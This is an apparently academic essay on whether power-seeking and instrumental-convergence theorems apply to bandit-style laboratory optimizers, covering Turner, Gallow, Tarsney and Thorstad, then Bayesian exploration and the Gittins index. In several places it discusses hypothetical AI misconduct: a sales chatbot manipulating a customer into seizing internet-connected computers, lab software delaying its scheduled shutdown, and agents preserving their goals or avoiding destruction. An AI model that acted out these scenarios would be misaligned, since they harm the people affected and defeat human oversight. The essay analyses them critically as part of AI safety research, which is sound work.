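But the ratio comes entirely from comparing one arm with four. Any other arm could take the place of arm 1, and the learner would tend to avoid it by the same margin. If we compare arm 1 with only arm 3, the count is 24 to 24. A procedure that chose uniformly at random would also pick one of the other four arms 80% of the time. None of this gives the learner a reason to prefer an arm because of what it leads to.

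The earlier theorems give a similar count for the ten-armed bandit written as ten states. Each arm is a state in which the optimizer can stay, so for most reward functions, the policy with the highest long-run average reward settles on an arm other than arm 10. The same is true of every other arm. Part of the theory of power-seeking therefore applies to a bandit in this form, but it shows only that any given arm is unlikely to be the best of ten.

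Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* to show why it matters whether a procedure is retargetable over moves or over final outcomes. The player starts with five possible moves. If the player will die unless it climbs down a ladder, a procedure that is retargetable over moves will tend to pick one of the other four moves and die. A procedure that is retargetable over final outcomes will instead tend to keep its options open by climbing down, because only a player that survives can reach the many outcomes in later rooms.

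For this reason, they list retargetability over actions among the situations where their results are of less or no concern, calling it "less concerning, but also less practically useful". A system that people can direct only towards individual actions, and not towards longer-term results, is a limited tool. This limitation doesn't matter in a true bandit, because the choice of arm has no longer-term effects. It would matter if the same laboratory wanted software to plan a synthesis with several dependent steps.

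### Does the answer depend on how we write the states?

The equal POWER of the ten arms could seem less impressive given a dispute on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. A commenter called Ofer argued there that almost any environment can look like this if the modeller describes its states in a certain way.

His example was a student who writes about every action in a blog that no one reads. If the modeller counts the blog's contents as part of the state, two courses of action that used to lead to the same state now lead to different ones, because they leave different blog posts behind. Routes never rejoin, so the map of possible futures becomes a tree. If the student also has the same number of actions available at every point, each branch divides into the same number of new branches. With independent rewards drawn from the same distribution for every state, POWER is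 then equal everywhere. (If the tree has a last level, states near the end can have less POWER than earlier ones, but every action still leads one level down.)

The same trick works on the laboratory sample. Originally, finishing the sample left one possible outcome, while holding it left nine. Suppose the software can press any of nine buttons at every step, even after the sample is finished, and the state includes a log of every press. The buttons no longer affect the finished sample, but each sequence of presses produces a different log. Finishing now leaves as many possible futures as holding does, so the difference in POWER disappears even though nothing has changed in the laboratory.

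A related but opposite objection is that a modeller could claim that a single state is a million states that look alike, and most reward functions would then favour going there. In both cases, the theorems seem to depend on the modeller's arbitrary choices.

Turner replied in *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, also published as *MDPs are not subjective*. He argues that once a system's builders have decided what information it receives as its state and which actions it can output, the behaviour of the real environment determines the rest of the MDP. A claim about the number of states can therefore be false. For example, *Pac-Man*'s "game over" state would be an enormous number of different states only if the system's input distinguished between them, and in the ordinary game it doesn't. Turner accepts that if it did, optimal policies would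 tend to run into the ghost, because dying would offer so many outcomes to choose from.

One reader answered that this only moves the arbitrary choice to the design of the input. In a version of *Pac-Man* with just three states (the start, death by ghost and living happily ever after), avoiding the ghost would no longer keep more outcomes open. In the discussion below *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, Turner replied that the theory doesn't need a single correct design. To predict how a future system will behave, he said, one should consider the designs its builders might use, estimate which goals it would have under each, and see what the theory predicts. He thought it plausible that the choice of design would make little difference in practice, but did not claim to have shown this.

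Turner and Ofer disagreed more deeply about a chatbot that works as a salesperson. Its state is all the text written so far, and it can keep writing even after the customer has closed the window. Both agreed that POWER is equal in every state. Turner concluded that this environment has no instrumental convergence, since nothing can expand or restrict the chatbot's ability to produce text. Ofer replied that a chatbot rewarded for the customer's payments might still do best by writing a message that manipulates the customer into starting a process that takes control of most internet-connected computers. Turner pointed out that this concerns one reward function, whereas instrumental convergence is a claim about most of them. Ofer thought counting all possible reward functions was the wrong test, because real systems are more likely to have goals with short descriptions. Part of the disagreement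 was a misunderstanding, as Ofer had in mind states that recorded the whole physical world and not only the text.

Turner's reply seems right. An unread blog belongs in the model only if the system's inputs include it, and most real environments have no log that keeps recording a system's choices after the system is destroyed. But Ofer's example shows that equal POWER is weak evidence of safety on its own. POWER is an average over reward functions, and averages can be equal even when a particular reward function makes some early action very valuable for its later effects.

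The direct argument does not have this weakness. Suppose a laboratory adds a complete log of past runs to the state of its ten-armed bandit, as most automated laboratories could, since they keep such a record. Every sequence of recipes then leads to a different state. But the same ten recipes are available after every sequence, with the same average yields, so the future is worth the same amount whatever the log contains. The difference in value between two recipes is still the difference between their immediate rewards.

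This holds only if the reward for each run depends on that run alone. Suppose a reward function gives 1 after the second run if the log shows recipe 3 followed by recipe 7, and 0 otherwise. Choosing recipe 3 first is then worth γ, all of it instrumental. The argument fails here because an earlier choice affects a later reward, so the problem is no longer a bandit. Even so, recipe 3 has no general advantage, since another reward function favors recipe 4 in the same way.

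Reward functions that depend on the log could arise in practice. For example, a laboratory looking for surprising materials might reward its software for results that differ from earlier ones. Running a recipe would then reduce the later reward for similar recipes. Washing the reactor thoroughly would remove the carry-over in the equipment but not in the reward. To establish that a loop is a true bandit, one has to check both how it calculates rewards and how it resets its hardware.

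### Harm without power-seeking

An optimizer with no reason to seek power can still choose something dangerous. A recipe might give the highest yield and also release a toxic gas into the building. If the gas doesn't contaminate the reactor or affect later runs, the loop is still a bandit. Unless the reward includes a penalty for the gas, the optimizer will choose that recipe on every run, just as it would choose a harmless one with the same yield.

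Preventing this requires someone or something to recognize the hazard in advance. Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models on safety risks in scientific laboratories*, tested 19 AI models on questions and scenarios about laboratory safety. None of the models tested on identifying hazards was more than 70% accurate. Newer models may do better, but a typical Bayesian optimizer doesn't try to identify hazards. It has a list of allowed settings and a score for each run, with no information about danger beyond what its designers put into them.

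An arm can also score well because the measurement is wrong. The A-Lab, an automated laboratory in Berkeley, mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials, then uses software to identify the product from its X-ray pattern. If the software finds too little of the target material, the laboratory can try another recipe. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski et al., 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds out of 58 targets in 17 days. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman et al., 2024) re-examined the products and concluded that none of them was a new material. Among other problems, it found that the automated analysis of X-ray patterns was not yet reliable.

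Optimization can make errors of this kind worse. Suppose 1,000 recipes have true yields of at most 85%, but an instrument wrongly reports 95% for ten of them. An optimizer that maximizes the reported yield will settle on one of those ten. Repeating the run won't expose the mistake if the instrument makes it every time.

Making the optimizer more short-sighted would not help with either problem, because the discount rate does not affect which arm a bandit optimizer prefers. The laboratory has to exclude or penalize the dangerous recipe and check the instrument against an independent measurement.

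## Do decision theorists draw the line in the same place?

The boundary between bandits and sequential problems does not depend on the MDP framework. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), and Tarsney both use ordinary decision theory, with no discount rate and no stream of rewards. Both find that an agent with unknown goals tends to favour choices that leave it more options later, and neither finds this tendency where no later choices remain. They differ over how much we can infer from this tendency about real AI systems, and Thorstad argues that we can infer very little.

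### Goals drawn at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving a number to every way the world could turn out, which he calls a "world". The agent chooses the act with the highest expected utility, meaning the average of these numbers weighted by how likely each world is if the agent performs that act. Since we don't know the agent's desires, he treats them as a random draw that meets three conditions:

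- The number has the same average for every world.
- Each number is as likely to exceed that average by a given amount as to fall short of it by the same amount.
- Learning how much the agent likes some worlds gives no information about how much it likes the others.

Gallow also assumes that a world includes the agent's own choice. Suppose four recipes each reliably make a different material, and a fifth makes one of the four at random. If the software's preferences depend only on the material, the fifth recipe can never be strictly better than all the others, because one of the reliable recipes always makes the material the software ranks highest. If its preferences can also depend on how the material was made, it might prefer the fifth. Gallow calls the richer description a "grand world" decision and uses it because real agents could have such preferences.

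For any two acts in a one-off choice, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either one (proposition 3). The same was true of the laboratory sample at γ = 0, where holding it and finishing it were equally likely to be the better choice.

With three or more acts, even odds in every pair do not mean that each act is equally likely to be the best. Gallow shows this by adding an assumption that the numbers follow identical normal distributions. Our uncertainty about an act's expected utility then has a standard deviation proportional to

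√(Σ P(W)²)

where P(W) is the probability of each world if the agent performs the act. A recipe with one certain result scores 1, and a recipe with four equally likely results scores 1/2. If the choice is between one predictable recipe and two of these unpredictable ones, the predictable recipe has about a 40% chance of being the best and the others about 30% each. The predictable recipe also has a 40% chance of being the worst. Averaging over four results pulls a recipe's value towards the middle, while a single result is more often very good or very bad.

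This is the bias towards "leaving less to chance", and it is limited. To be the best, an act must beat every rival, and it beats any given rival only half the time, so no act in a one-off choice can be more than 50% likely to be the best. Gallow also proves that each act in a choice among *n* has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being the best, which is 25% when there are three acts.

The bias towards certainty appears only in the forecast of someone who doesn't know what the agent wants, not in the agent's own preferences. It also has no clear connection with survival or resources. Gallow suggests that an agent that makes itself more intelligent may leave more to chance, because it can't foresee what it will choose afterwards.

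### Choices that lead to more choices

Gallow finds a different bias in sequences of choices. In one of his examples, an agent sees a new prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait. If there are ten prizes, the agent must take the last one if it has refused the rest. With identically distributed desires, each prize has a 1/10 chance of being the agent's favourite, so the agent takes the first prize with probability 1/10 and waits with probability 9/10. As γ approached 1, holding the laboratory sample was also optimal with probability 9/10. With only two prizes, waiting leads to a single outcome, just as taking does, and the probability of waiting falls to 1/2.

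Similar reasoning supports one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of goals. Suppose the agent will later choose between *a* and *b*, and can first adopt new desires that would make it choose *a*. Keeping its present desires gets it whichever of two worlds it prefers, while changing them gets it one fixed world. With identically distributed desires, it keeps its present desires two times in three. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* argues that rationality does not require goal preservation, because an agent that drops a goal does not neglect the means to any goal it has.

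Neither of these biases has any effect in a bandit, because every first choice leads to the same number of plans. With ten recipes and two runs, for example, there are 100 possible sequences, and ten begin with each recipe.

### Sticking to a plan

Decision theorists disagree about how a rational agent should handle a sequence of choices. A sophisticated chooser predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and chooses now based on that prediction. A resolute chooser selects the best complete plan at the start and follows it, even if a later step no longer looks best by then.

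Gallow separates them with a puzzle about an agent that wants only paperclips. People who can perfectly predict its behaviour worked out yesterday whether it would hand over 1 paperclip today. If they predicted that it would, they gave it 100 in advance. Before deciding, the agent can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning the prediction.

Suppose the agent always picks the act that would be the best news about its paperclips. If it doesn't know the prediction, it hands over the 1 paperclip, because doing so is a sign that it already has the 100. Once it knows the prediction, handing over the paperclip is only a loss, so it refuses. The best plan is to give up nothing to avoid learning the prediction and still hand over the 1 paperclip, for a gain of 99. A resolute chooser follows this plan. A sophisticated chooser foresees that it would refuse once it knew the prediction, so it gives up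 90 paperclips to stay ignorant and ends up with 9. If it could bind its later self to the plan, it would act like the resolute chooser.

This conflict does not arise in the prize game, where both kinds of chooser wait unless the first prize is their favourite. The distinction matters to Gallow's argument because a resolute chooser treats a whole sequence of choices as a single choice among plans, so Gallow's results for one-off choices apply to those plans.

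When Gallow posted a draft on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that this approach missed the point because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later, and the one-off model has no actions that do this. The reader proposed a simulated world with a million time steps and a state made up of 1,000 numbers. The agent could edit the numbers slightly or spend time gaining intelligence, technology and resources, which would let it edit them more effectively later. The reader expected most random goals to favour gaining these early.

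Gallow replied that, given any two plans, a resolute agent is still equally likely to prefer either one. He saw two opposing biases in the reader's world. More plans begin by gaining power, which makes the agent more likely to begin that way, but those plans also leave more to chance, which makes each of them less likely. He did not know which bias was stronger.

An agent that is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans can still have a strong tendency to begin in a particular way. This happens in the prize game, where nine of the ten plans begin by waiting. We can therefore still detect power-seeking when we treat a sequence as one choice among plans, but we have to group the plans by their first step, because Proposition 3 alone does not reveal it.

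Another reader questioned whether any distribution could meet Gallow's conditions if the number of worlds had no limit. Gallow assumes a finite number, in which case independent normal draws meet the conditions. The same reader raised a more serious doubt about the independence condition, since worlds that share features should appeal to an agent to a similar degree. If the nine later prizes are so alike that the agent values them equally, waiting offers no more real choice than a single prize would, and the probability that the agent waits drops from nine tenths to one half.

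### Why Gallow thinks the biases are weak

A bias towards having more choices can make an agent more likely to risk death. Gallow imagines an agent that can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. If it can play at most twice and its desires are normally distributed, it plays in the first round about 64% of the time, because playing opens up more plans. The safe option keeps the agent alive but leaves it no further choices in the game, and random desires are not weighted towards survival.

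Gallow also warns that "more likely" does not mean "likely". People asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they will probably say neither. And it is not obvious that an agent would have more choices in a world without humans, since other agents create many of the decisions it faces. He concludes that the biases give at best weak support to Bostrom's claim that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating machine superintelligence.

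### Power as a set of available lotteries

Tarsney defends more of the original idea. He models a situation as a finite decision tree with choices, chance events and final outcomes. A complete strategy assigns a probability to each outcome, and he calls this list of probabilities a lottery. An agent's power at any point in the tree depends on the set of lotteries it can still obtain.

Like Gallow, he draws goals at random, but under different conditions. Swapping the utilities of two outcomes must leave the probability of a goal unchanged, no region of possible goals can have zero probability, and the agent must care about something. He does not require independence. A kind of advantage is weakly convergent if a random agent is always at least as likely to choose the option that has it as the option that lacks it, strictly convergent if the agent is always more likely to choose the option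 that has it, and absolutely convergent if the agent is almost certain to.

He then defines power in four ways:

| Sense of power | One position has more power if it offers | A random agent's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | every lottery the other offers, and more | More likely to choose it |
| Interiority | every lottery the other offers, and all small variations on them | Almost certain to choose it |
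| Permuted inclusion | what inclusion requires, after some relabelling of outcomes | At least as likely to choose it |
| Permuted interiority | what interiority requires, after some relabelling of outcomes | More likely to choose it |

Holding the sample gives more power than finishing it, by permuted inclusion. If we swap the finished sample with treatment 1, as in the earlier counting argument, the options left after finishing are included among those left after holding.

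When no choices remain, an agent has exactly one lottery left. A set with one member can't strictly contain another such set, with or without relabelling, so two final options never differ in power in any of the four senses. A one-run experiment therefore offers no power to gain in Tarsney's framework. The agent may still prefer one recipe's results to another's. Suppose it chooses between a certain outcome and an even gamble between two others. An agent that is happy with two of the three outcomes and dislikes the third prefers the certain outcome in two of the three cases, depending on which outcome it dislikes. An agent that wants only one of the outcomes prefers the gamble in two of the three cases. Gallow's even odds do not hold here because these goals are not symmetric around their average, but neither preference has anything to do with keeping options open.

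Tarsney treats destruction in a similar way, because an agent that no longer exists has only one lottery. If a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, its options include the destroyed agent's, which favors survival. He admits this is an idealization. Under Gallow's richer description, being dead and being alive but idle are different outcomes, so the surviving agent's options no longer include the destroyed agent's.

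Gallow objects that some definitions make the value of power trivial. If power is the ability to pursue one's goals without giving anything up, it is useful only in the way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney accepts that his first results are elementary but thinks they have consequences. For example, if one position has more power than another by interiority, any agent with goals will accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach the more powerful position.

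### Positions that cannot be ranked

But many positions can't be ranked by power, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could always predict even which choice is more likely (proposition 5). In an example adapted from his proof, a process can produce ten materials. One piece of equipment lets the agent rule out any one of them and makes the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise the probability of any one material to 1/4 and leaves the rest at 1/12 each.

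An agent that likes nine of the materials and dislikes the tenth should choose the first piece of equipment, which guarantees a good result, while the second gives one only 11 times in 12. An agent that wants just one material should choose the second, which raises its chances of getting that material from 1/9 to 1/4. Someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which piece of equipment it is more likely to prefer.

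The exception is absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for every goal, and near-absolute power is almost as good. Instrumental convergence is therefore more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a realistic chance of near-absolute power. Tarsney thinks it may be of little predictive use where many agents compete and seeking power is risky, as among humans today. In a bandit with ten predictable arms, where POWER is already at its maximum, the optimizer also has absolute power over which of the ten results comes next.

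### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, separates three claims that arguments about AI risk often run together:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity.

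Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he says he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument for catastrophe depends on the third claim. He thinks the theorem of Turner and colleagues supports at most a tendency to keep options open and avoid shutdown. An agent with that tendency could be seeking the best position from which to help humanity or save whales.

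This objection seems correct, and Turner and colleagues only conjecture that seeking power leads to taking resources from others. Tarsney adds that one person's power need not reduce anyone else's. If each person in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza toppings another suggested, each has absolute power over the pizza. A laboratory might still care about the weaker claims. Software that delayed a scheduled shutdown to finish its experiments would be a problem even if it posed no threat to humanity.

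Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave. If the agent can move freely within a large enough network, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. Either designers can remove the danger by building Dreamland, or agents will see that its states are much alike and value them similarly, in which case counting states is not a good guide to what agents would choose.

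Turner's argument that a system's inputs and its real environment determine the MDP is a partial reply. Dreamland has many states only if the system's inputs distinguish them, and their number matters only if the system might value them differently. This doesn't justify counting states in general, because the theorem gives equal weight to every permutation of the rewards, including those that assign very different rewards to nearly identical states. The reader who doubted Gallow's independence condition found the same weakness. To predict shutdown avoidance, we need evidence that the system would value the outcomes it could reach by avoiding shutdown differently enough to want a choice among them.

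Thorstad's objection about "motivational inertness" is that an agent maximizes its own reward function, so its behaviour doesn't depend on how many permutations of that function would make another action optimal. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of options creates many more permutations in which a crime has the highest value, but doesn't make this person more likely to commit one.

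The best reply to Thorstad is that the count is for an observer who doesn't know which goals training has produced. Krakovna and Kramar restrict the count to training-compatible goals, but they still rely on random selection among them. Tarsney adds that even a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be cause for concern. Thorstad's point still holds against anyone who treats the share of permutations as the probability that a particular system will seek power.

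In the 2024 paper, Thorstad also complains that such models make agents clever enough to overpower humanity but too simple to understand why they shouldn't. This complaint is weaker for laboratory software, because a typical Bayesian optimizer only maximizes a score and has no moral understanding to restrain it. Its designers also know what the score is, so they can often work out directly whether a given action would raise it, without counting other reward functions.

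### Which conclusion the objections weaken

All of these objections concern the inference that an agent in a sequential environment will seek power. An environment may offer several forms of power that no one can rank, or many later options that the agent regards as interchangeable. Keeping options open may require sacrificing too much, or the agent's other values may rule it out. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* raises the more basic problem that these arguments require an account of what it means to "promote" a goal.

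None of this affects the conclusion that no action in a stateless loop has more instrumental value than another, because the direct argument for that conclusion doesn't depend on sampling goals or ranking positions by power.

An older model, which Thorstad also criticizes, depends on later steps in the same way. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015) imagined an agent that divides resources among the regions of a universe. If the agent doesn't care about a region, it will strip that region of resources whenever they are more useful elsewhere. Thorstad finds this unsurprising and notes that designers could make the agent care about the region where humans live. The agent can use the resources it takes only at the next time step, so it would have no reason to take them if the process ended after one step.

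Gallow's richer description of outcomes lets his agents care about a whole history. An agent might, for example, want the second run to use a different recipe from the first. The direct argument assumes that goals don't depend on history in this way, so it doesn't cover them. It also doesn't cover rewards that depend on the laboratory's log.

The direct argument also concerns reasons, and Thorstad points out that artificial agents may not be well described as optimizing goals. A system that had picked up a habit of requesting more equipment might keep requesting it in a loop where extra equipment could never improve a result.

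## Does learning itself give a bandit optimizer something to seek?

Learning gives a bandit optimizer something to seek, but only information about its own options. The argument that every arm leads to the same future assumed that the optimizer already knows each arm's average reward. If it has to learn these averages, each pull can change what it knows, and better knowledge leads to better choices later. Some arms then have more instrumental value than others, even in a reactor that resets perfectly.

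### Belief states

Suppose a recipe called U either works or fails, and nobody knows how often it works. The optimizer can represent its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the success rate, and this distribution is its belief state. If it starts out treating every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then after *s* successes and *f* failures it expects the next run to succeed with probability

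(s + 1)/(s + f + 2)

The recipe's estimated probability of success is 1/2 before any runs. It rises to 2/3 if the first run succeeds and falls to 1/3 if it fails. The counts of successes and failures contain everything learned about the recipe from past runs, so they can serve as the state of a Markov decision process.

As *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, explains, an agent in a bandit problem collects information from the world but doesn't otherwise affect it. Its belief state changes while the state of the environment stays the same. The optimizer therefore faces a sequential decision process whose states are beliefs:

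V(b) = maxₐ E[Rₜ₊₁ + γV(b′) | b, a]

Here *b* is the optimizer's present belief and *b′* is its belief after seeing the result. When the payoffs were known, the second term was the same for every arm and cancelled. Now it depends on the arm, because the optimizer learns different things from different arms.

The same construction works for an environment whose physical state changes. Combining the physical state with the belief gives a "hyperstate", and the process over hyperstates is a Bayes-adaptive MDP, which *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) credits to Duff (2002). The best policy in this process balances exploration and exploitation as well as possible, given the optimizer's initial beliefs. In a stateless loop, the physical part of the hyperstate never changes, so only the belief matters.

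The power-seeking theorems do not carry over directly to belief states, because they permute rewards among states, and a belief that recipe U works two times in three already fixes the expected reward for running it at 2/3. The optimizer can expect an experiment to help it choose better, but not to raise its estimate of the recipe on average. Before the first run of U, its estimate is 1/2, and the run will change that to either 2/3 or 1/3, which average to 1/2.

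### A two-round example

Suppose the laboratory also has a recipe K, which is known to work half the time. There are two rounds, each success gives a reward of 1, and there is no discounting. The simplest way to find the best plan is to start with the last round and work backwards, a method that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning via Deep, Sparse Sampling* (2019) describes for hyperstates in general.

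| First round | Expected success rate of U | Best choice in the second round | Expected reward in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| U succeeds | 2/3 | U | 2/3 |
| U fails | 1/3 | K | 1/2 |
| K succeeds or fails | 1/2 | Either | 1/2 |

The first run of U is equally likely to succeed or fail, so the two plans are worth

U first: 1/2 + (1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 13/12

K first: 1/2 + 1/2 = 1

Both recipes have the same expected reward in the first round, so the difference of 1/12 is entirely instrumental. It comes from being able to repeat U after a success and abandon it after a failure. With discounting, the difference is γ/12, so an optimizer that counts only the next reward (γ = 0) is indifferent between the two recipes.

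The figure of 1/12 is an average over all the success rates U might have. If U actually works 40% of the time, trying it first earns only 0.86 on average, which is less than sticking with K earns. The information has value according to the optimizer's beliefs, which can be wrong.

Trying U to learn about it can also lose more reward than it gains. If K works 60% of the time, trying U first loses 0.1 in the first round and gains only 1/30 in the second. K is still the better first choice with three rounds, but with four, trying U and staying with it until it fails is worth about 2.43, against 2.40 for running K throughout. A longer campaign gives the optimizer more chances to use what it learns.

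### The Gittins index

Working backwards soon becomes impractical. An arm with up to 50 recorded results has 1,326 possible combinations of successes and failures, and ten such arms together have more than 10³¹. Gittins and Jones showed in 1974 that, under certain conditions, it is enough to calculate one number for each arm and pull the arm with the highest number. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (2015) points out that one table of these numbers then works for any number of arms.

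The number is the Gittins index. To calculate it, imagine that the optimizer has only one arm and can stop whenever it likes. The index is

G(b) = max over stopping rules of E[Σ γᵗRₜ₊₁] / E[Σ γᵗ]

where both sums run from the first pull (t = 0) until the optimizer stops. *Tabular and Deep Reinforcement Learning for Gittins Index* (2024) describes this ratio as the expected discounted reward per unit of discounted time. It is also a price. According to *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026), the index is the highest price per round still worth paying to keep playing.

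A simple rule for recipe U is to keep running it until the first failure. At γ = 0.9, this gives an expected discounted reward of 1.73 over 2.56 expected discounted runs, a ratio of 0.68. Rules that allow a failure after several successes do slightly better, and the best of them gives an index of about 0.70. The optimizer should therefore prefer the untested recipe to one that is known to work 69% of the time, even though U's expected success rate is only 50%. At γ = 0.99 the index is about 0.87, so greater patience makes the untested recipe much more attractive, although it made no difference when the payoffs were known.

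The classical result requires an endless series of rounds, a constant discount rate below 1, and one pull per round. An arm must not change while the optimizer pulls others, and its results must reveal nothing about the others. Wang (2023), in *The Gittins index is optimal for dynamic allocation with conditionally independent filtrations*, weakened the assumption of independent rewards to conditional independence. Discounting is harder to remove because, according to *Infomax strategies for an optimal balance between exploration and exploitation* (2016), such an index exists only for the discounted problem.

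Few laboratories meet all these conditions. A budget of 50 runs is finite, and a reactor run at 90 °C provides a good deal of information about what would happen at 91 °C. The index still helps show what a learning optimizer has reason to seek, because each arm's index depends only on that arm's own record. For normally distributed rewards, *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* shows that greater uncertainty about an arm never lowers its index. In this setting, an uncertain arm is attractive only because of the rewards it might itself yield on later pulls.

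### Good's theorem

An optimizer rewarded for failures would value the experiment on U just as highly. It would repeat U after a failure and switch to K after a success, again gaining 1/12. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that a rational agent never expects to do worse by making a free observation before it decides.

The proof compares an agent that chooses now with one that looks first. The first must pick a single act to cover every possible result of the observation, so it gets the maximum of the averages. The second can pick the best act for each result, so it gets the average of the maxima, which is never smaller. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government setting taxes. Choosing the best tax regime for each state separately must raise at least as much total income as imposing any one regime on the whole country.

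The gain is strictly positive if some possible result would change the decision. In the second round of the example, an agent that knows nothing new about U expects 1/2 from either recipe. An agent that has seen one run of U expects the average of 2/3 and 1/2, which is 7/12.

Others had the idea before Good. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds a closely related argument in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Hosiasson. Torsell also mentions an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1954 proof by Leonard Savage.

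Bostrom's list of convergent aims includes better cognition, and learning more about one's options is a modest form of it. This aim therefore still applies in a bandit, where the others have nothing to act on. Good's theorem applies to each goal separately, unlike the power-seeking theorems, which count reward functions. The goal affects only how much an optimizer gains from learning, and the gain is zero if all results are equally good under that goal.

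One of the theorem's assumptions, as Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge*, is that the experiment does not alter anything relevant to the later decision. This is close to the definition of a stateless loop. Skyrms illustrates the point with a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and lights it to check that it is. In laboratory terms, this test has carry-over because it uses up the match.

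Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel only if they didn't already know who the villain was. Software rewarded for surprising results would be in a similar position. The theorem also fails for agents that treat their own choices as evidence about what someone has predicted, such as Gallow's paperclip agent, which gave up 90 paperclips to stay ignorant of a prediction.

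Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample is an unmarked clock. At a glance, an observer can tell the hand's position only to within one place either way, and can't tell exactly which positions the glance has ruled out. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of these three are even. A glance therefore always supports the wrong answer about whether the position is odd or even, and someone who knows this should refuse to look before betting on it. A laboratory optimizer is less likely to have this problem, because it receives each measurement as a definite number and can record that number exactly. The measurement may be wrong, but a model of the noise can allow for that.

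### How far the interest in information goes

In a bandit problem, information is useful only if it could change which arm to pull. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) states more generally that optimal exploration reduces only the uncertainty that matters for future returns. A map of the building or the contents of a technician's email would not help software choose between U and K unless they contained something relevant to that choice.

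The best choice does depend on one fact outside the reactor, the number of rounds left. If K works 60% of the time, K is the better first choice with three rounds left and U is better with four. Knowing in advance when the campaign will end would therefore help a learning optimizer. But no arm in a bandit can provide this information, so the optimizer has no reason to prefer an arm for it.

With a uniform prior, learning about U can also add at most 1/8 per round on average, because it does not add new recipes or improve the old ones. An optimizer that knew exactly how often U works would run U whenever the rate was above 1/2 and K otherwise. It would earn 5/8 per round on average, compared with 1/2 for an optimizer that never learns anything.

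In the last round, information is worth nothing because there is no later choice for it to improve, so an optimizer maximizing total reward should run the recipe with the highest expected reward. A chemist who wants only the best recipe at the end of the campaign has a slightly different problem, which *Reinforcement Learning* calls best-arm identification. In this problem, the last experiment is still useful because the chemist selects a recipe after it. Testing U once before choosing between U and K raises the expected success rate of the selected recipe from 1/2 to 7/12. Every run is valuable only for its information, and that information has no further value once the chemist has chosen.

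### Planning ahead in Bayesian optimization

Most Bayesian optimization software doesn't plan over belief states, because standard acquisition functions such as expected improvement look only one experiment ahead. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (2026), a tutorial, says these functions are popular because they are easy to compute.

Lookahead methods also consider what the optimizer could do after seeing the next result. A two-step version of expected improvement, ignoring measurement noise, scores a candidate *x* as

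EI₂(x) = EI(x; D) + E[max EI(x′; D plus the result at x)]

where *D* is the data so far and the maximum is over the choice of the second experiment, *x′*. To estimate the second term, the software imagines a possible yield at *x*, updates its model as though that yield were real, and finds the best follow-up experiment. It repeats this for many possible yields and takes the average. The belief state here is the model's distribution over the whole unknown function, and the imagined yields are its possible transitions.

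The computation grows quickly with each additional step planned ahead, because every imagined result requires another search. With 1,000 candidates and ten imagined yields for each, a one-step method calculates 1,000 scores. A direct two-step calculation needs 10 million, and a three-step calculation needs 100 billion. Practical methods use shortcuts, but Folch, Shafei and colleagues (2024) report in *Transition Constrained Bayesian Optimization via Markov Decision Processes* that lookahead methods usually plan fewer than three steps ahead.

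Recent evidence on whether the extra computation helps is mixed. In *How Many Initial Points Does Bayesian Optimization Need?*, Cheon, Odgers and colleagues (2026) counted how many experiments it took to find the highest point of an unknown function on a grid of 1,331 points. One-step expected improvement needed about 94 experiments when it started from a single random point and 76.4 when it started from 16, the best number of starting points. With few starting points, it wasted many early experiments on the corners of the grid, where the model's uncertainty was greatest. Two-step lookahead needed about 72.9 experiments, roughly 5% fewer than the one-step method's best, and the number of starting points mattered less. Cheon and colleagues treat this result as preliminary, and it comes from only one function.

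*Direct Regret Optimization in Bayesian Optimization* (2025) found no consistent gain. It compared methods on the Ackley function, a standard test problem with many local peaks, with five and ten variables. One method was the knowledge gradient, which scores an experiment by how much it is expected to raise the model's best prediction anywhere. The table gives the best value found after 100 iterations, averaged over ten trials. Higher is better, and a perfect score is 0.

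| Method | Five variables | Ten variables |
|---|---|---|
| Expected improvement, one step | −16.56 | −19.29 |
| Expected improvement, two steps | −16.87 | −19.69 |
| Knowledge gradient, one step | −5.58 | −5.74 |
| Knowledge gradient, two steps | −5.19 | −7.61 |

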